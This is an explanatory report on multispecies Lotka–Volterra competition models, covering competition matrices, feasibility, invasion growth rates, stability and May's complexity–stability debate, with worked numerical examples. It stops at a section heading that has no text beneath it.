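# Generalized multispecies Lotka–Volterra models and the stability of crowded communities

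## The multispecies competition model and the questions put to it

The generalized Lotka–Volterra model is a set of equations for the sizes of populations that live in one place and affect each other's growth. Ecologists use it to study which populations will persist when many share the same resources, as grasses do in a meadow or bacteria do in a gut. The model can describe anywhere from a few populations to hundreds. Each population would grow to some limit if it lived alone, and the others usually keep it below that limit.

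Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, sort most work on ecological communities under three problems: which species live together and in what numbers, what the community does (recycling nutrients, for instance), and how it responds to a disturbance or a new species. The Lotka–Volterra model applies mainly to the first and third. Unlike consumer–resource models, it does not track resources such as food, water or light, and includes them only through the effect that one species has on another's growth. Akjouj, Barbier and colleagues (2024), in *Complex systems in ecology*, a review of the mathematics, consider this loss of detail worthwhile because the equations can be solved when there are many species.

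### From one population to many

Start with a single population of N individuals. With nothing to hold it back it would grow by a fixed proportion r each year, its intrinsic growth rate. Now let that proportion fall in a straight line as the population fills its habitat, until it reaches zero at a size K, the carrying capacity. This is logistic growth:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The left-hand side is the rate at which N changes. With r = 0.5 per year and K = 1,000, a population of 100 grows at a rate of 45 individuals a year, a population of 500 grows at 125, and a population of 1,200 shrinks at 120.

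A second species takes up some of the room. The competition coefficient α₁₂ converts its individuals into equivalents of the first species:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

If α₁₂ is 0.5, two individuals of species 2 slow the growth of species 1 as much as one more individual of species 1 would. The coefficients α₁₂ and α₂₁ can differ. For example, a tall plant can shade a short one heavily and lose almost no light to it.

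For S species the bracket simply collects a term from every one of them:

dNᵢ/dt = rᵢNᵢ(1 − (Σⱼ αᵢⱼNⱼ)/Kᵢ)

Here i is the species whose growth is in question, j runs over all S species including i, and αᵢⱼ is the effect of one individual of j on i, relative to one more individual of i. It follows that αᵢᵢ = 1. Together the coefficients form the competition matrix, with one row for each species affected. Here is an invented example for three species, with the carrying capacities alongside:

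| | from species 1 | from species 2 | from species 3 | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on species 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 730 |
| on species 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 | 620 |
| on species 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 630 |

Each row lists everything that limits one species, and each column lists one species' effects on the others. Species 2 strongly limits both of its neighbours, while species 1 has little effect on species 3.

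"Generalized" means that the coefficients may have either sign. A negative αᵢⱼ means that species j helps species i, so a predator and its prey have a positive coefficient in the prey's row and a negative one in the predator's. Carrying capacity has no meaning for a predator that starves when alone, so many authors write the equation without K. Akjouj and colleagues do this and also reverse the sign, so a competitor has a negative entry in their matrix. Cui and colleagues' coefficient is the one used here multiplied by rᵢ/Kᵢ. Coefficients from one paper may therefore need converting before they are used in another's formula.

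In this equation, each additional individual of species j lowers the per-capita growth rate of species i by the same amount, whether ten or ten thousand are already present. Few real growth rates are linear in this way. Cui and colleagues justify the linear form as an approximation. They expand an arbitrary growth function around an equilibrium and keep only the first-order term. The coefficients therefore hold only near the equilibrium where they were measured, and they may change when a different set of species is present. This makes an interaction matrix measured in a community of five species weak evidence about how the community will behave after two of them are lost.

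### Two competitors

With two species, the outcome depends on whether each can grow from small numbers in a habitat the other has filled. Species 1 can do so if K₁ > α₁₂K₂, and species 2 can if K₂ > α₂₁K₁. If both conditions hold, the species coexist. If only one holds, the species that meets it drives the other out. If neither holds, whichever species starts with a large enough lead wins. Both conditions can hold only when α₁₂α₂₁ is below 1, so at least one species must limit itself more than its rival limits it. Even if two species have the same r and K, they cannot coexist for long when both competition coefficients are 1.5.

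### Equilibrium, feasibility and invasion

An equilibrium is a set of population sizes at which no population changes. In the three-species example, populations of 500, 300 and 400 are in equilibrium. Species 1 then carries a load of 500 + 0.5 × 300 + 0.2 × 400 = 730, exactly its carrying capacity, and the loads on the other two species also equal their carrying capacities. There are other equilibria, because an absent species stays absent. Each choice of which species to leave out, including none, gives a candidate. Three species have eight candidates, and S species have 2 to the power S, which for fifty species is more than a thousand trillion.

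An equilibrium is feasible when every population in it is above zero, which the algebra does not guarantee. If the carrying capacity of species 2 falls from 620 to 400 and nothing else changes, the same three equations give populations of about 626, −25 and 583. A population cannot be negative, so the three species cannot coexist at equilibrium.

Without species 2, the other two species settle at about 616 and 568. Their combined load on species 2 is 0.4 × 616 + 0.3 × 568, or about 417. The invasion growth rate is the growth rate of a species when it is rare among residents at equilibrium. For species 2, with r₂ = 0.5 per year, it is r₂(1 − 417/400), or about −0.02 per year, so a few newcomers would decline by about 2 per cent a year. With the original capacity of 620 instead of 400, the rate would have been about +0.16, and the newcomers would have established themselves.

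Feasibility and invasion agree in this example, but they don't always. Two species might each have r = 0.5 and K = 1,000, with competition coefficients of 1.5 in both directions. They have a feasible equilibrium at 400 each, but either species, when rare, has an invasion growth rate of 0.5 × (1 − 1,500/1,000) = −0.25. One has to disturb that equilibrium to see why it is useless.

### Stability and eigenvalues

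An equilibrium is locally stable if the populations return to it after a small disturbance. Checking this requires eigenvalues, each of which is the rate at which one pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks.

With weaker coefficients of 0.5, the same two species rest at 667 each. Any small disturbance of the pair is a mixture of two patterns. In the first, both populations are too high or too low by the same number. This pattern shrinks at a rate of 0.5 per year and halves in about 1.4 years. In the second, one species is too high by as much as the other is too low. This imbalance shrinks at only 0.17 per year and takes about 4.2 years to halve, because each species' loss makes room for the other's gain. The eigenvalues, −0.5 and −0.17, are both negative, so the equilibrium is locally stable.

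With competition coefficients of 1.5, the equilibrium at 400 individuals of each species has eigenvalues of −0.5 and +0.1. If both species start above 400 by the same amount, they return to equilibrium. But if one gets ahead of the other by ten individuals, its lead doubles in about seven years and keeps growing until the other species is gone. One positive eigenvalue makes an equilibrium unstable, however fast the other patterns of deviation die away.

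A community of S species has S eigenvalues, which come from its community matrix. This matrix contains the effects of each species on the others' growth near equilibrium. In this model, it is the competition matrix with each row i multiplied by −rᵢNᵢ/Kᵢ. If an eigenvalue is complex, the populations oscillate around the equilibrium, and the eigenvalue's real part is the rate at which the oscillations grow or die down.

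Global stability is a stronger property that requires the populations to return after any disturbance that drives no species extinct. The equilibrium with 667 of each species is globally stable, so populations that start at 5 and 2,000 still end at 667 each. With the stronger coefficients, the equilibrium with 1,000 of species 1 and none of species 2 is locally but not globally stable. A few arrivals of species 2 die out, but if a disturbance leaves 300 of species 1 and 600 of species 2, species 2 takes over. Eigenvalues describe only the response to small disturbances, so they do not reveal this.

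### How stability became the question

The model is named after Alfred Lotka, whose book *Elements of Physical Biology* appeared in 1925, and Vito Volterra, whose 1926 paper on fluctuations in the abundance of species is reprinted in the anthology *Foundations of Ecology*. Both wanted to explain why predator and prey populations rise and fall in cycles, and later writers extended the equations to larger numbers of species.

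Most ecologists of the time thought about large communities without such equations, and many believed that complexity made a community stable. The Santa Fe Institute's press traces the idea back at least to Forbes in 1880. The ecologist Robert MacArthur quantified it in *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability* (1955), which calls a community unstable if an abnormal abundance of one species markedly changes the others. If a species becomes too common, many predators share the surplus, and if it becomes scarce, its predators have other things to eat. So the more routes by which energy can climb through the food web, the more stable the community. MacArthur measured this as S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of energy that takes route i (his S is stability, not the number of species). A single food chain scores zero and four equally used routes score log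 4, about 1.4. He argued that the Arctic, with few species, can hardly reach the necessary stability and its populations vary a great deal, while tropical species can have narrow diets because there are so many of them.

The formula is weaker evidence than it looks, because MacArthur chose it partly so that stability would rise with the number of links. His case depends mainly on the verbal argument about shared surpluses and alternative foods. He also assumed that each population varies directly with the food energy reaching it, which rules out the overshoots that Lotka and Volterra had set out to explain.

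The first serious challenge came from people who weren't studying ecology in particular. At the University of Illinois, Mark Gardner, guided by the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, filled matrices with random numbers and tested by computer whether the systems they represented were stable. In *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems*, Gardner (1968) gave every variable a self-effect between −1.0 and −0.1, so that it would settle down if left alone. The effects between variables ranged from −1.0 to 1.0, and Gardner varied the share that were zero. These are community matrices as defined above, with the equilibrium assumed to exist.

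For three in four systems to be stable, 12 per cent of the possible effects between variables had to be zero with two variables, 58 per cent with four, and 83 per cent with ten, which leaves about 15 of 90 effects. The change from unstable to stable also became more abrupt as systems grew. With ten variables, almost every system was unstable below roughly 85 per cent zeros and stable above it. Gardner could only test a sample of matrices because each ten-variable one took an IBM 7094 about 1.25 minutes. He guessed that the share of zeros needed would level off for larger systems, using 90 per cent as an example. He and Ashby published trials with four, seven and ten variables in *Nature* in 1970, stating the result in terms of connectance, the share of possible pairs that interact.

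In 1972 Robert May replaced the trials with a mathematical result. A large random community loses stability when the product of the number of species, the connectance and the variance of the coefficients exceeds a fixed limit. At a given variance, the share of pairs that can interact in a stable community therefore falls toward zero as species are added, contrary to Gardner's guess that it would level off. May's result also reversed MacArthur's conclusion, since extra species and extra links make May's communities less stable.

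Ecologists have argued about May's result ever since. Akjouj and colleagues observe that field data have never clearly supported it, and they sort the replies by the step of his argument that each one disputes. Real ecosystems may be less complex than they look, because few species meet in any one spot or because most interact weakly. They may be far from equilibrium. Their interactions may have a structure that random numbers don't capture. Or May's mathematics may be right but matter less than it seems, because a community that loses its stable equilibrium can keep fluctuating without losing any species. May himself seems to have favoured the explanation from structure, and wrote of the "devious strategies" by which nature keeps diverse communities stable.

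According to the same review, part of the trouble was that people did not distinguish between the existence of an equilibrium, its stability and the persistence of the species. It is safer to take these questions in order, because the stability of an equilibrium has no biological meaning if it includes a negative population, such as minus 25 individuals.

1. Write down the competition matrix, from measurements or from what is known about the resources. When there are too many species for that, draw the coefficients at random with a plausible average and spread.
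2. Solve for the equilibrium with every species present, and check that it is feasible.
3. Find the eigenvalues at that equilibrium, and check whether it is globally stable too.
4. If the species cannot all stay, look for a smaller group that can live together and that none of the excluded species can invade.
5. Find out whether the survivors settle down at all or keep fluctuating.
6. Pick out one population, treat the others as its surroundings, and work out whether it lasts and at what size.

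## Writing down the competition matrix

A community of fifty species has 2,450 competition coefficients, besides the fifty on the diagonal that equal 1 by definition. Hardly anyone can measure that many, but a modeller can calculate them from what each species eats or from its position on a scale of resource use, give every pair the same value, or draw the values at random. The choice depends mostly on how much the modeller knows about the species.

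### Coefficients from shared food

MacArthur worked out the link between food and competition coefficients around 1970. Think of several grazing animals and the plants they eat. The amount of plant β is R_β. Left alone, the plant grows logistically at rate s_β up to a capacity Q_β. Grazer i has an appetite c_iβ for it, so each animal eats c_iβR_β. A unit of the plant gives v_β in energy, an animal needs m_i to break even, and any surplus goes into offspring:

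dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ(Σ_β v_β c_iβ R_β − mᵢ)

dR_β/dt = s_β R_β(1 − R_β/Q_β) − R_β Σⱼ c_jβ Nⱼ

The grazers affect each other only through the plants. Now suppose that plants regrow much faster than herds change size. For any given herds, the plants then sit at the level where regrowth balances grazing. Setting the second equation to zero gives that level:

R_β = Q_β(1 − Σⱼ c_jβ Nⱼ/s_β)

Putting this into the first equation removes the plants:

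dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ(rᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼNⱼ), with rᵢ = Σ_β v_β c_iβ Q_β − mᵢ and aᵢⱼ = Σ_β (v_β Q_β/s_β) c_iβ c_jβ

This is the Lotka–Volterra model. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry gives the form used here, with αᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ/aᵢᵢ and Kᵢ = rᵢ/aᵢᵢ. The coefficient aᵢⱼ measures how much the diets of i and j overlap, summed over all the plants. A plant counts for more in the sum if it is nutritious or abundant, and for less if it grows back quickly.

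Cui and colleagues give numbers for two consumers and two resources, which will do for two grazers living on grass and shrubs. Grass has a capacity of 4.8 and shrubs 2.85, and every v, s and m is 1. Grazer 1 has appetites of 0.5 for grass and 0.3 for shrubs, and grazer 2 has 0.4 and 0.6. Then:

- a₁₁ = 4.8 × 0.5² + 2.85 × 0.3² = 1.457
- a₂₂ = 4.8 × 0.4² + 2.85 × 0.6² = 1.794
- a₁₂ = a₂₁ = 4.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 2.85 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.473

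So α₁₂ is 1.01 and α₂₁ is 0.82. If N counts thousands of animals, the carrying capacities are about 1,548 and 1,466. Adding one grazer 2 slows grazer 1's growth slightly more than adding another grazer 1 would, because grazer 2 eats more in total. The two still coexist, at about 387 and 1,148 animals, with grass at 1.67 and shrubs at 0.56. If grazer 2 shifted most of its appetite to shrubs (0.1 for grass and 0.9 for shrubs), α₁₂ and α₂₁ would fall to 0.69 and 0.43.

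The competition coefficients are symmetric because the calculation uses the same numbers for what an animal eats and what it gains. An animal that tramples grass without eating it requires two sets of numbers, one for what it needs and one for the damage it does. In general, a row of the matrix reflects what a species needs, and a column reflects what it uses up.

The formula for R_β gives a negative value if the herds are large enough, a weakness in the derivation that, according to Cui and colleagues, the literature often ignores. The plant is then extinct and drops out of every sum, which changes all the coefficients it contributed to. As long as no plant disappears, MacArthur's coefficients, unlike most, don't depend on which grazers are present.

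### Species along a niche axis

A modeller often knows roughly where each species feeds but not its appetite for each item. Seed-eating birds, for example, can be ordered by the seed size they prefer. In 1967, MacArthur and the ecologist Richard Levins likewise treated a species' niche as a position on a resource axis. *A note on the complexity of evolutionary dynamics* (2018) extends their model from separate resources to a continuous range, so the sum over resources becomes an integral.

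The usual choice is a bell curve of appetite around each species' favourite resource, with standard deviation w. If all species have the same w and the supply is even along the axis, the overlap of two species a distance d apart is

α = exp(−d²/4w²)

Closer species therefore compete harder, and the coefficient approaches 1 as they become identical. For a row of evenly spaced species:

| Spacing | On the nearest neighbour | On the next one along |
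|---|---|---|
| 0.5w | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| w | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 1.56w | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 2w | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The limiting similarity of MacArthur and Levins is how similar species can be and still coexist. Suppose two residents have equal K and a newcomer lies exactly between them, at a distance d from each. If α is the competition coefficient at distance d, the coefficient between the residents, which are 2d apart, is α⁴, and each settles at K/(1 + α⁴). Their combined competitive effect on the newcomer is 2αK/(1 + α⁴). If the newcomer's capacity is also K, it can invade only when 2α is less than 1 + α⁴, which requires α below 0.544 and therefore a spacing d above 1.56w.

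The limit is not strict. At a spacing of w the load on the newcomer is 1.14K, so a newcomer with a capacity 15 per cent above the residents' can still invade. A long row of equal species that are all present from the start has a stable equilibrium at any spacing.

However, that equilibrium can be very weakly stable. The disturbance that fades most slowly is one in which every second species is too common and the species between them are too rare. With r = 0.5 per year, it halves in about eight years when species are spaced 2w apart, but takes about 13,000 years at a spacing of w. Any run of bad weather would overwhelm such a slow recovery. Robert May and MacArthur made this argument in 1972 and concluded that species in a fluctuating environment must stay roughly one w apart.

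A cruder version replaces the axis with a checklist. In *Niche overlap and Hopfield-like interactions in generalised random Lotka-Volterra systems*, Rozas Garcia, Crumpton and Galla (2023) give each species a set of yes-or-no traits. Two species compete in proportion to the number of traits on which they agree minus the number on which they differ. With ten traits, two species that agree on seven compete, but two that agree on only three help each other in the model, which overlap in food could never produce. The checklist therefore makes more sense for pairs that are fairly alike than for the rest.

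### One coefficient for every pair

The simplest matrix has 1 on the diagonal and the same α everywhere else. It suits cases where nothing is known that distinguishes one pair of species from another, and it makes the equilibrium abundances easy to calculate by hand.

The coefficient α can also be interpreted in terms of food. Suppose each species eats one resource that all the species share, with appetite a, and one that no other species eats, with appetite b. If all the resources carry equal weight, MacArthur's formula gives α = a²/(a² + b²) for every pair. Equal appetites give 0.5, and an appetite for the shared resource twice as large as for the private one gives 0.8. This α can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when b = 0.

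The equal matrix leaves out variation between pairs. Every species faces the same competition from each rival, so any differences in outcome must come from K. The model therefore can't represent a species that loses because two particular neighbours both eat its food.

### Coefficients drawn at random

With many species and little data, a modeller can specify only the statistics of the competition coefficients instead of a value for each pair. Akjouj and colleagues recommend this for large communities because the exact matrix usually cannot be determined. The modeller chooses a mean, the spread σ of a single coefficient, the connectance C and the reciprocal correlation ρ.

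To fill in a pair, first decide whether the two species interact at all, with probability C. If they don't, both coefficients are zero. If they do, draw two independent standard normal numbers, x and y, and set

αᵢⱼ = mean + σx

αⱼᵢ = mean + σ(ρx + √(1 − ρ²) y)

With a mean of 0.3, σ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5, x = 1 and y = −1, the coefficients are 0.40 and 0.26. When ρ is 1, the two species affect each other equally, and when ρ is 0, their effects are unrelated. When ρ is −1, a species that does more harm than average to its partner suffers less than average in return. If the mean is also zero, one species gains what the other loses, as with predator and prey. When competition comes from overlapping resource use, as in MacArthur's model, ρ is likely to be near 1.

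When the mean is not zero, the missing interactions add to the variation, because a zero lies further from the average than most of the real coefficients do. In the example above, with C = 0.5, the coefficients of interacting pairs have a spread of 0.1, but all off-diagonal entries, zeros included, have a spread of 0.17.

The exact shape of the distribution may not matter much. Sidhom and Galla (2024), in *Higher-order interactions in random Lotka-Volterra communities*, use normal distributions and expect many of their results to hold for others with the same mean and variance, as long as extreme values are not too common. Independence between pairs is harder to defend. When three grazers all live on grass, every pair competes for the same reason, and independent draws ignore that connection. In a resource model with fifty species and ten resources, 500 appetites determine all 2,450 coefficients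 between species. *Soft Modes as a Predictive Framework for Low Dimensional Biological Systems* (2024) describes this in terms of rank. A matrix derived from ten resources has rank at most ten, however many species there are. A matrix of independent random coefficients has no such limit, so using one amounts to assuming that every species is limited by something of its own.

### What a fixed coefficient leaves out

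A third species can change the competition coefficients between two others, however the modeller obtained them. Suppose nutrients arrive from outside at a steady rate, as they do for bacteria in a chemostat (a culture vessel with a constant inflow and outflow), instead of regrowing like grass. Cui and colleagues show that each nutrient then contributes to the coefficients in proportion to the square of its equilibrium concentration. If a third species halves the concentration of a nutrient, that nutrient's contribution to the competition between the other two falls to a quarter, even though those two species have not changed.

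One can add such effects directly, as higher-order interactions. Sidhom and Galla put a term βᵢⱼₖNⱼNₖ into the growth of species i for every pair of other species j and k. For fifty species that means 58,800 extra coefficients, so many that one almost has to draw them at random. Sidhom and Galla find that with three-species terms, more competition can make a community more stable and more diverse, which never happens in the pairwise model. A model without these terms may therefore get the direction of an effect wrong, not only its size.

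Saturation is a more ordinary problem, since an animal can only eat so fast. Many microbial models, including the one in *Dynamic metabolic adaptation can promote species coexistence in competitive microbial communities*, make growth on a nutrient proportional to c/(h + c), where c is the nutrient's concentration and h is the concentration that gives half the maximum growth. A rival that lowers the concentration from 9h to 8h reduces the species' growth by about 1% of its maximum. Lowering it from 2h to h reduces growth by nearly 17% of the maximum, so no single αᵢⱼ describes the rival's effect in both cases.

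The fast-resource assumption may also be wrong. Slow plants do not move the equilibrium, since plant abundances are constant there, but they can change whether the populations reach it. Rowland-Chandler, Goyal and Shou (2026), in *Resource supply dynamics control stability and chaos in complex ecosystems*, simulated large communities in which resources respond on the same timescale as consumers. As they weakened the link between what a species consumes and what it gains, communities with self-renewing resources went from stable to chaotic, and then to runaway growth. Communities with resources supplied from outside stayed stable over a much wider range and skipped the chaotic stage. A steady inflow keeps a heavily used resource from disappearing, which makes its level less sensitive to further consumption. When resources are fast, both kinds of supply reduce to Lotka–Volterra equations and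 can become impossible to tell apart, so the matrix may not show which kind a community has, even though the difference strongly affects stability when resources are slow.

### Starving or fighting

Ecologists distinguish exploitation, in which one species uses up what another needs, from interference, in which it harms the other directly, such as by attacking it. Garvey and Fowler (2024), in *The Principle of Competitive Survival*, argue that the classical equations describe only interference. In their view, competitors for food "might starve, but they do not fight", whereas the classical model is one of "antagonism, aggression and warfare". They support this with their own model, which represents resources explicitly and in which any number of populations coexist stably on any number of resources, even one.

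This contradicts the competitive exclusion principle, a standard result under which the number of consumer species limited only by resources cannot exceed the number of resources at equilibrium. Each of the two grazers breaks even only at certain combinations of grass and shrubs, and both break even together at just one, 1.67 of grass and 0.56 of shrubs. A third grazer with appetites of 0.45 for grass and 0.40 for shrubs would take in 0.97 there, less than the 1 it needs, and would die out. With a shrub appetite of 0.50, it would take in 1.03 and multiply until at least one of the original two was gone. All three could persist only if the third grazer's intake there happened to be exactly 1.

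Garvey and Fowler's populations avoid this because of how they grow. Each follows dNᵢ/dt = rᵢNᵢ(1 − Nᵢ/Kᵢ), and resources affect growth only by setting Kᵢ. If rivals deplete the resource until Kᵢ falls from 1,000 to 10, two newcomers of one population still grow at 80 per cent of their maximum rate, because only their own numbers, relative to Kᵢ, slow their growth. A rare population can therefore grow unless the resource is completely exhausted, so no population can go extinct. The coexistence comes from the term Nᵢ/Kᵢ, which works like a private resource for each population, rather than from the explicit resources added to the model.

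Such self-limitation may well exist, through territories or diseases that spread within one species. *Coupling-induced oscillations in two intrinsically quiescent populations* (2015) notes that terms for it can let many species live on few resources. But self-limitation is an extra assumption about the species and needs its own evidence.

The classical equations also don't always describe warfare. MacArthur's grazers obey them without ever touching each other. Garvey and Fowler themselves acknowledge that models with fast resources can reduce to the classical form. According to *Awakened oscillations in coupled consumer-resource pairs* (2014), the effects of exploitation and interference look exactly the same after this reduction, and the two sets of coefficients add.

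They do have a point about very strong competition. If each species consumes resources in proportion to what it gains from them, the product α₁₂α₂₁ can't exceed 1 (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the overlap sums). Two such species therefore can't reach the state in which each excludes the other and whichever starts ahead wins. Coefficients of 1.5 in both directions need another explanation, which could be fighting or waste. Suppose the first species has needs of 0.6 and 0.2 for two equally weighted resources, and the second has needs of 0.2 and 0.6. If each destroys mostly what the other needs (0.2 and 0.6 for the first, 0.6 and 0.2 for the second), the formula gives 1.67 in both directions without any fighting.

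### Signs and scales

Two differences in notation cause errors when coefficients or formulas are copied from one paper to another. The first is the sign. Akjouj and colleagues, Sidhom and Galla, and Rozas Garcia and colleagues all give competitors negative coefficients. Copying a coefficient of 0.5 with the wrong sign turns two competitors, each with K = 1,000, into mutualists that settle at 2,000 each instead of 667. With coefficients of 1 or more, the same mistake makes both populations grow without limit.

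The spread is easier to get wrong because the mistake is hard to notice. Many papers on large communities write the variance of a coefficient as σ²/S and its mean as μ/S, so that the total effect on a species doesn't grow with the number of rivals. Their σ is therefore √S times the σ in this report. A published σ of 0.5 for a community of 100 species means that each coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.05, and reading it as 0.5 makes the variance 100 times too large. The mean needs converting too. When Cui and colleagues simulate 200 species with μ = 2, the average coefficient is 0.01.

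## Checking that all the populations can be present at once

At equilibrium, the load on every population that is present equals its carrying capacity, as in the first three-species example:

Σⱼ αᵢⱼNⱼ = Kᵢ

When all S species are present, this holds for each of them, which gives S linear equations for the S unknown population sizes, or αN = K in matrix notation. The community is feasible if every population size in the solution is positive. The growth rates rᵢ do not appear in the equations, so changing them while the carrying capacities stay fixed affects how fast the populations change but not whether the community is feasible.

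A computer solves fifty such equations almost instantly. According to *Strata of Ecological Coexistence via Grassmannians* (2025), if the matrix is nonsingular, the solution is the only possible equilibrium with all species present. In a singular matrix, at least one row is a linear combination of the others. The simplest case is two species whose coefficients are all 1. If their carrying capacities are equal, any two abundances that add up to that capacity form an equilibrium, but if the capacities differ, no equilibrium contains both species.

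### Equal competitors

When every pair has the same coefficient α and every species has the same K, all the populations have the same size N at equilibrium. Each species then carries a load of N from itself and αN from each of its S − 1 rivals, so N + (S − 1)αN = K, and

N* = K/(1 + (S − 1)α)

This is positive for any α above zero, so any number of equal competitors passes the check. Each species becomes rarer as more are added, while their combined numbers level off near K/α.

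The equality matters a great deal, though. Suppose the carrying capacities differ but α is still the same for every pair and below 1. If T is the total of all the populations, the equation for species i becomes Nᵢ + α(T − Nᵢ) = Kᵢ, so Nᵢ = (Kᵢ − αT)/(1 − α). Species i is present only if Kᵢ is greater than αT. Adding up all the equations gives T, and the condition is then that Kᵢ must exceed the average carrying capacity multiplied by Sα/(1 + (S − 1)α). With α = 0.5 and an average K of 1,000:

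| Species | Size of each if all are equal | Total | Lowest K that keeps a species present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 667 | 1,333 | 667 |
| 10 | 182 | 1,818 | 909 |
| 50 | 39 | 1,961 | 980 |
| 100 | 20 | 1,980 | 990 |

In a community of two species, one can persist with a carrying capacity a third below the average, but in a community of a hundred, a shortfall of just over 1 per cent drives a species extinct.

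### Three species that fit only in pairs

Species that can coexist in every pair may still be unable to coexist all together, as the following example of three species with K = 1 shows. Species 1 and 2 affect each other weakly, with a coefficient of 0.1 in both directions. Each of them affects species 3 with a coefficient of 0.6, and species 3 affects each of them with a coefficient of 0.2.

Every pair coexists. Species 1 and 2 settle at 0.91 each. Species 3 settles at 0.45 beside either of them, while its partner stays at 0.91. With all three together, species 1 and 2 must have the same size n, because their equations are identical, and the system reduces to two equations:

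1.1n + 0.2N₃ = 1

1.2n + N₃ = 1

The solution is n = 0.93 and N₃ = −0.12. Since N₃ is negative, the three species cannot all be present. When species 1 and 2 are at equilibrium with each other, their combined load on species 3 is 0.6 × 1.82 = 1.09, which exceeds its capacity of 1. The load from either species alone would be well below that capacity.

Species 3 would persist if its carrying capacity rose by a little over 9 per cent, or if the coefficient of 0.6 fell below 0.55. Less obviously, it would persist at about 0.09 if species 1 and 2 competed more strongly with each other, at 0.3 instead of 0.1, because both would be scarcer. Cutting the carrying capacity of species 1 from 1 to 0.8 also works, but species 3 then persists at only 0.02. So making conditions worse for one species can increase the number that coexist.

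Random fluctuations can have a similar effect. *Coexistence and extinction in stochastic Lotka–Volterra systems with Volterra–Lyapunov stable interactions* (2026) adds noise to the growth rates, for a class of matrices under which any feasible equilibrium is globally stable. The test for long-run coexistence is still to solve one linear system and check the signs of the solution. In one of the paper's examples, noise on one species increases the number of survivors. This may happen because fluctuation lowers a population's long-run growth. A population that loses half one year and gains half the next ends up smaller. In the trio, species 3 would survive if noise lowered species 1's long-run growth about as much as the cut from 1 to 0.8.

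### How much change a community tolerates

A feasible solution for one set of carrying capacities gives little reassurance if a slight change in the weather would make it infeasible. The example at the start, with populations of 500, 300 and 400, has a comfortable margin. The table shows how far each carrying capacity can move, with the other two held still, before some species disappears:

| | Now | Lowest | Highest |
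|---|---|---|---|
| K of species 1 | 730 | 326 | 1,268 |
| K of species 2 | 620 | 417 | 1,102 |
| K of species 3 | 630 | 299 | 1,534 |

At the lowest value, the species itself disappears. At the highest, it has become so common that it pushes out a neighbour.

The feasibility domain is the set of all combinations of carrying capacities (or of growth rates) that keep every species above zero. Because αN = K, any positive population sizes N give carrying capacities K in the domain, so it consists of all mixtures, with positive weights, of the columns of the competition matrix α. Doubling all the capacities doubles all the populations. The domain is therefore a cone with its tip at zero and one edge for each column.

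With two species, the cone is a wedge in the plane of K₁ and K₂. Without competition, it fills the 90 degrees where both capacities are positive. If both coefficients are 0.5, the ratio K₁/K₂ must lie between 0.5 and 2, and the wedge is 37 degrees wide. With coefficients of 0.9, it narrows to 6 degrees. The narrower the wedge, the more measurement error matters. For two species with equal capacities and coefficients of 0.94, as for neighbours half a niche width apart, an error of 0.06 in one coefficient can change the prediction from coexistence to exclusion.

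Ecologists call this kind of tolerance structural stability. It concerns changes in the conditions, whereas local and global stability concern changes in the populations under fixed conditions. In *On the structural stability of mutualistic systems* (2014), Rohr, Saavedra and Bascompte applied the idea to communities of mutualists, such as plants and their pollinators. They argued for measuring how much the growth rates can vary without ending coexistence, rather than looking for one set that allows it, since some set usually will. They also separated feasibility from stability for one way of assigning strengths to mutualistic interactions. *Feasibility and coexistence of large ecological communities* (Grilli, Adorisio and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to food webs and random matrices.

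Their measure, Ξ, is the size of the cone of growth rates divided by the size it would have if the species did not interact. (If all species limit themselves equally, this cone is the same as the cone of carrying capacities.) For the pair with coefficients of 0.5, Ξ is 37/90, or 0.41. For two mutualists with coefficients of −0.5, it is 1.59. Ξ can exceed 1 because mutualists can both survive in some conditions where one of them has a negative growth rate and would die out alone.

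Large communities require a trick. One could draw growth rates at random, in all directions, and count how many give positive populations, but even without interactions only one draw in 2 to the power S succeeds, which is far too few when S is large. The preprint by Grilli, Adorisio and colleagues (2015), *The geometry of coexistence in large ecosystems*, describes a way around this, which is to draw the populations instead. Every draw of positive populations is feasible by construction, and the matrix gives the growth rates that would produce it. The remaining task is to correct for the matrix squeezing some regions and stretching others. For species that limit themselves equally, the result comes to

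Ξ = |det α| × the average of 1/|αu|^S

Here u is a random vector of positive populations, scaled to length 1, and |αu| is the length of the vector of carrying capacities those populations require. The determinant, det α, is the factor by which the matrix α changes volumes. Grilli and colleagues kept drawing random values of u until the estimated error fell below 5 per cent.

The analysis covered only matrices for which any feasible equilibrium is globally stable, so that Ξ measures coexistence and not merely positive solutions. This excludes pairs such as the one with coefficients of 1.5, whose equilibrium is feasible but unstable. In large random communities, Ξ depended only on S and on the mean, spread and reciprocal correlation of the coefficients. Communities with quite different kinds of interaction had the same Ξ if these four values matched. The mean has the largest effect. Adding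 species or links shrinks the domain if the mean is competitive and enlarges it if the mean is mutualistic, until mutualism is strong enough for populations to grow without limit.

Grilli and colleagues then compared their formula for random matrices with the layouts of 89 real mutualistic networks and 15 food webs. The formula predicted the size of the domain well for the mutualistic networks, accounting for 98 per cent of the variation, but overestimated it for the food webs. Only the lists of which species interact came from the field, and the interaction strengths were drawn at random. The comparison is good evidence about the arrangement of links, but it doesn't show how much change those particular communities could tolerate.

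Two cones of the same size can also differ in shape. For three species, the cone cuts a triangle out of a sphere, and a small step is more likely to leave a long thin triangle than a regular one of the same area. Each side corresponds to a pair of species and is shorter when the two affect the community in more similar ways. The mutualistic networks had domains about as large as those of random networks but much less regular, so a small change in the wrong direction could end coexistence. Earlier simulations had tried different starting points and disturbances, and Grilli and colleagues think the irregular shape may explain why they disagreed about whether the structure of such networks helps species persist. *Time-varying ecological interactions characterise equilibrium and stability* (2025) uses the shape to calculate the probability that each species will be the first to go extinct if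 conditions change in a random direction.

### The missing step in the stability debate

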